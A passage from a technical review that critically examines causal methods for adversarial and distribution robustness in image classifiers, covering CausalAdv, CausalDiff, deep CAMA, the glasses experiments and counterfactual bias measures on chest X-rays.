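The glasses task of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen is the clearest case. They trained a classifier on 20,000 photographs in which glasses were linked to low image quality. With ordinary training, its error was 2% on similar photographs and 65% on photographs where the link was reversed. With their conditional-variance penalty, computed across photographs of the same person, the errors were 13% and 28%. The penalty removed much of the reliance on image quality, but it raised the error by eleven points on photographs like the training ones, where quality did help predict glasses.

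The penalty worked better when each of 5,000 photographs was paired with a recompressed copy of itself, so that only the quality differed within a pair. Adding the same copies to the training set without the penalty made no noticeable difference, because every copy also showed glasses in low quality and so preserved the link between glasses and low quality.

Another experiment includes a control that bears on the causal graph. A network was trained to tell men from women on 16,982 photographs in which mostly the men wore glasses. Its error was 2.00% on test photographs with the same pattern and 38.54% when the pattern was reversed. The penalty, based on only 500 grouped photographs, raised the first error to 5.85% and lowered the second to 24.07%. Grouping the photographs by gender alone gave no improvement on the reversed set. This fits the model, in which label and identity together determine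 the content but the label alone does not.

Neither task involved a search for the most damaging change to each picture. The results show that a classifier can depend on a style that people barely see, and fail when that style's link to the label changes. They don't show that an attacker's perturbations work through such a style.

Tang and colleagues used artificial images of shapes and coloured blocks. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks, but attacks on a network trained with their mask-based method could succeed only by altering the shape. So gradient attacks change style when style is predictive and easy to alter. However, the blocks were designed to have both properties, so we can't infer from this experiment how often photographs contain anything like them.

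#### Points drawn from the assumed graph

Zhang, Chen and colleagues generated all 2,000 points of the toy data in *CausalDiff* from the same graph that their method assumes. They compared four models under a 100-step attack. In the table, the margin is the smallest change per value that flips a correct answer, and the last column shows how much the attack lowers the probability of the correct class.

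| Model | How it classifies | Margin | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | Directly from the data point | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Generative | By the label that makes the point most probable | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| One latent variable | From a single inferred cause of both point and label | 5.30 | 0.32 |
| Content and style | From inferred content only | 6.28 | 0.22 |

The discriminative model had the highest accuracy on natural data points, but the attack reduced it to 0%. When the attacker could move each value by 6.4, the model with one latent variable still classified 61.4% correctly, and the model that separates content from style classified 71.8% correctly. Separating content from style, the distinctive causal step, therefore adds about ten percentage points, while inferring a common cause of the data point and its label adds about sixty.

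The accuracy at the largest budgets may be too high. If each image has about sixteen values and the entries of the random mixing matrix are standard normal draws, each value has a standard deviation of about 4. With a budget of 6.4, an attacker can then move most pairs of points from opposite classes to a shared midpoint. A classifier gives the midpoint one answer, so it must be wrong about one point of every such pair, and no classifier could score much above 50% against a perfect attacker. On those assumptions, a score of 71.8% would mean that the search missed some attacks. A matrix with larger entries would remove the problem.

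#### Shifted digits

Zhang, Zhang and Li trained deep CAMA on centred handwritten digits and tested it on digits shifted up, down or sideways. Without adaptation, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network. Its advantage became clear after they used unlabelled shifted digits to adjust the part of the model that handles the manipulable causes M. Adjusting it on sideways shifts also helped with vertical ones, and 1% of the shifted test digits was enough. By contrast, training an ordinary network on one kind of shift could make it worse on the other.

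The experiments also test a wrong graph, which is rare in this literature. The measurements were synthetic, with known causes, and the graph deliberately listed some effects of the label as other causes of the label's effects. Accuracy dropped, but the model still beat an ordinary network as long as the mistake was not too severe. This comparison tests the graph because the method stays the same and only the arrows change.

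The results of the attacks on digits are harder to interpret. Deep CAMA withstood the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent much better than an ordinary network, and adaptation added another 20 to 40 points. But the paper's definition excludes attacks computed from the true label, so success against these attacks can't confirm the definition. If the attacker computed the perturbations before the adaptation, they were also aimed at a model that had since changed.

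### Photographs with unknown causes

#### The gain in *CausalAdv*

Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested their method on ordinary image collections. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The table shows their results at the best point in training.

| Training method | Natural images | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
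| Adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% |
| Adversarial training with the style losses | 80.42% | 54.44% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% |
| TRADES with the style losses | 81.22% | 54.55% |

The gains are 2.5 points and 0.9 points. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.2, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On a larger network, the style losses raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, from 49.58% to 51.56% for adversarial training and from 52.46% to 54.09% for TRADES. These figures were competitive in 2021, when the best rival tested reached 53.74%. Three years later, a network in the scaling study discussed above reached 73.71% under a standard set of attacks.

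The size of the gain depends on choices that the causal argument leaves open. The 54.44% accuracy comes from a version whose second classifier is a small neural network. Zhang, Gong and colleagues' formula for the style losses assumes a linear classifier, which reaches 53.36%. Minimising the mathematical bound itself, instead of their simplification of it, gave 52.98%. As the weight of the style losses rose from 0.2 to 2.0, accuracy stayed between 53.16% and 54.44%, with no steady trend.

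#### What stands in for style

The way *CausalAdv* estimates style is a good reason to look for another cause of the gain. It takes the part of the network's representation that the class scores don't use, adds noise to it, and trains a second classifier to predict the label from the result. The experimenter sets the noise variance, σ², by hand.

A ResNet-18 has 512 numbers in its last representation and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the "style" consists of roughly 500 directions that the main classifier doesn't currently use. Nothing constrains them to represent lighting, texture or background, and they change whenever the classifier's weights change.

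For a linear second classifier the noise never needs sampling. If w_i is the weight vector of the correct class, the formula adds

(σ²/2) · |w_j − w_i|²

to the score of every rival class j. With σ = 1 and two weight vectors a distance of 2 apart, the correct class needs a lead of 2 just to draw level. The noise thus works as a required margin. In effect, the style losses train the unused part of the network to recognise attacked images with room to spare, and that could improve robustness whether or not the causal graph is right.

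The ablation doesn't show whether the choice of "style" matters, because none of the four combinations in the table above replaces the orthogonal directions with random ones or with the whole representation. If either replacement gave the same gain, the choice would not matter.

Another result suggests that the style losses mainly counteract overfitting. Under adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines while the network keeps improving on its training images. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 46.38% for the ordinary version but only to 51.82% for the version with the style losses. This advantage is twice as large as the one at the peak.

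To test the explanation itself, Zhang, Gong and colleagues sorted images by how much the attack changed the predicted label distribution given image and style. They found that their method helped most where the change was largest. But those are mostly the images that the attack fools, and almost any successful defence would help most on them.

#### Stronger attacks and a retest

Zhang, Gong and colleagues also built an attack that targets their own training loss. It lowered accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%, and they concluded that the method is genuinely robust. But running the ordinary attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy to 48.05%, so neither attack had found the worst perturbations in 20 steps. The AutoAttack figures are better evidence of the method's robustness.

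Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested *CausalAdv* as a rival to their own method and obtained far lower accuracy than the original paper reported. Under AutoAttack, the version based on TRADES scored 8.76%, compared with 54.09% in the original paper, and the other version scored 24.36%, compared with 51.56%. I would not read these figures as a refutation of *CausalAdv*, because the retested networks probably differ a good deal from the original ones. In the same table, networks trained on attacks that change pixel values keep between 63% and 71% accuracy under AutoAttack and less than 5% under StAdv, which moves pixels around instead. The retested TRADES version is supposed to be trained on pixel changes too, but it scored 75.60% under StAdv. The other version classified only 70.22% of natural images correctly, about 15 points below the original.

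#### Where the robustness of *CausalDiff* comes from

*CausalDiff* (2024) reported an average accuracy of 86.39% on CIFAR-10 over three attacks: AutoAttack with a limit on the change to each pixel, AutoAttack with a limit on the total change, and StAdv. The best competing method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, averaged 82.38%. Like *CausalDiff*, it cleans the image with a diffusion model. It then picks the label under which the image is most probable, without using a style variable.

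| System | Natural images | AutoAttack, limit per pixel | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full *CausalDiff* | 90.23% | 83.01% | 89.84% |
| Cleaning step, then an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% | 82.23% |
| Search for content and style, no cleaning step | 91.21% | 69.14% | 91.21% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 89.45% |

The two parts of the system do better together than either does alone. But no row removes only the style variable, so the table doesn't show the separate effect of distinguishing content from style. Against StAdv, the full system and the rival without a style variable are level. On CIFAR-100, the full system led the same rival by 56.25% to 53.12%, but the rival did far better on natural images, with 80.47% against 65.62%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used random samples of 512 images, so the lead on CIFAR-100 amounts to 16 images.

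The row without the cleaning step is suspicious because StAdv did not lower its accuracy at all, although the same attack leaves adversarially trained networks with about 5%. The attack may have failed because the system is robust, or because the gradients were useless. To compute them, the attacker has to differentiate through a random, repeated search for the latent variables. That search starts from the encoder's guess and takes ten steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, so it ends close to where it began unless its gradients are very large. Yet classifying directly from the encoder's guess gave 0% under strong attacks, as an earlier section described, and the short search raises this to 69.14%.

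As precautions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues passed gradients through the entire system and used AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free method that they ran for 5,000 steps. They also tried an attack designed for randomised defences, but at 88.48% it did less damage than AutoAttack. A simple additional check would be to compute perturbations against the encoder alone and test the full system on them.

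To show that the system had separated content from style, they plotted the inferred variables for 5,000 test images. Content formed one cluster per class, with blurred borders between cats, dogs and birds, and style showed no visible relation to class. The plot includes only images that the system classified correctly. It is also a two-dimensional summary, so it could miss class information in the style variables. In their leakage audit, Bach and colleagues found class information in codes whose distribution showed no sign of it.

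#### Deep CAMA beyond digits

Deep CAMA does not carry over well to photographs. Zhao and colleagues report that it classifies fewer than half of natural images correctly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the retest by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, its accuracy was 32.19% on natural CIFAR-10 images and 3.38% under AutoAttack. Because its accuracy on natural images is so low, these results provide little evidence about its graph.

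Zhao and colleagues keep the graph and attach the generative classifier to features from VGG16, a standard network. On CIFAR-10, their model's accuracy under projected gradient descent stays above 80% at a perturbation size of 0.05 and is about 50% at 0.1, while the plain VGG16's accuracy drops below 20% before the perturbation size reaches 0.05. They tested only this attack and the fast gradient sign method.

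The gain in robustness probably doesn't come from modelling the perturbation. The model is trained only on natural images, with M set to 0, and the stated training objective for this case leaves out the network that infers M. The classifier still samples M from that network at test time, so these samples are close to arbitrary. The robustness must then come from the features or from the generative way of classifying.

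### Measuring reliance on style directly

Robust accuracy shows how often attacks succeed but not why. Two studies from 2026 instead measure how much a classifier depends on variables that shouldn't affect its predictions.

#### Changing a patient's age and sex

*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. It trains a causal generator in which sex, age, race, lung size and the disease cause the image. For each test patient, the generator infers the unobserved factors behind the image and redraws the X-ray for both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90. Counterfactual invariance would require the classifier to make the same prediction for all 16 versions. A correct generator can therefore establish counterfactual invariance, which the results described earlier showed that tests of independence can't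 do.

One measure averages a classifier's predictions over the 16 versions of an image and then computes the loss. Another computes the loss for each version and then averages. The two differ when the predictions vary across versions. If half the versions of a sick patient's image get a disease probability of 0.9 and half get 0.1, the loss of the average prediction is 0.69, but the average loss is 1.20. Other measures are the loss on the worst versions and how often the decision flips.

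To check the measures, Ibrahim and colleagues introduced biases of increasing strength. They raised the scores of female patients by a fixed amount, or deleted training images so that sex or age predicted the disease. On average over three runs, the ordinary test loss rose at 6.33 of the nine steps at which the bias grew, and the average loss over the 16 versions rose at 8.66. The strongest sex bias barely changed the ordinary loss, which was 0.443 compared with 0.444 for the unbiased classifier, but it raised the average loss over the versions from 0.594 to 0.699.

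The method is less good at measuring how much bias there is. In a test on X-rays from another hospital database, changing age and sex flipped 14.3% of the decisions of the classifier without planted bias, 15.8% with the strongest sex bias and 17.4% with the strongest age bias. Most of the flips therefore occurred even without planted bias. The classifier without planted bias may really use age and sex, or the generator may change more than it should, for instance by blurring signs of disease. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their measures depend on a realistic and causally valid generator. The method also needs recorded values of the attributes it changes, here age and sex, and most photographs have no record of lighting or viewpoint.

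#### Whether training on attacks reduces reliance on style

*CausalAdv* builds on adversarial training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that training on attacked images can make a classifier rely either more or less on style. In the paper's model, an example has a core feature, which always matches the label, and a spurious one, which matches it with probability ζ. Each feature forms two overlapping clouds of points, and the farther apart the clouds are, the easier the feature is to read. Wang, Pan and Wang train a linear classifier, perturb every training point against it, train a second classifier on the perturbed points, and test the second classifier on data where the spurious feature carries no information.

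When the attack had a limit on the change to each value, training on attacked points reduced reliance on the spurious feature if that feature's link to the label was moderate. If the link was strong, training reduced reliance only when the core feature was easier to read than the spurious one, and increased it when the spurious feature was easier. When the limit was on the total change, training on attacked points mostly increased reliance.

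A rough calculation shows why the strength of the link between the spurious feature and the label matters. Suppose the core feature always contributes 1 toward the correct label, while the spurious feature has size 2 but points toward the correct label in only 60% of examples. The spurious feature's average contribution is then 0.4. An attacker who reduces each average by 0.1 leaves 0.9 and 0.3, so the core feature's lead grows from 2.5 times to 3 times. If the spurious feature is right in 95% of examples, its average is 1.8. The same attack then leaves 0.9 and 1.7, so the spurious feature's lead grows from 1.8 times to about 1.9 times. Because the same loss shrinks the weaker signal by a larger proportion, training on attacked data tends to reinforce whichever signal was already stronger.

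Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training. All their data are synthetic and two-dimensional, because it is hard to measure how easily a feature can be read in real images. Their result still undercuts an inference that *CausalAdv* depends on. A network can become harder to attack while relying more on style, so the gain of 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 doesn't show whether the network came to rely on style more or less. Training the same network on faces with a planted link between image quality and label, then testing it with that link reversed, would show this. Zhang, Gong and colleagues used only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where nobody has planted or recorded the style.
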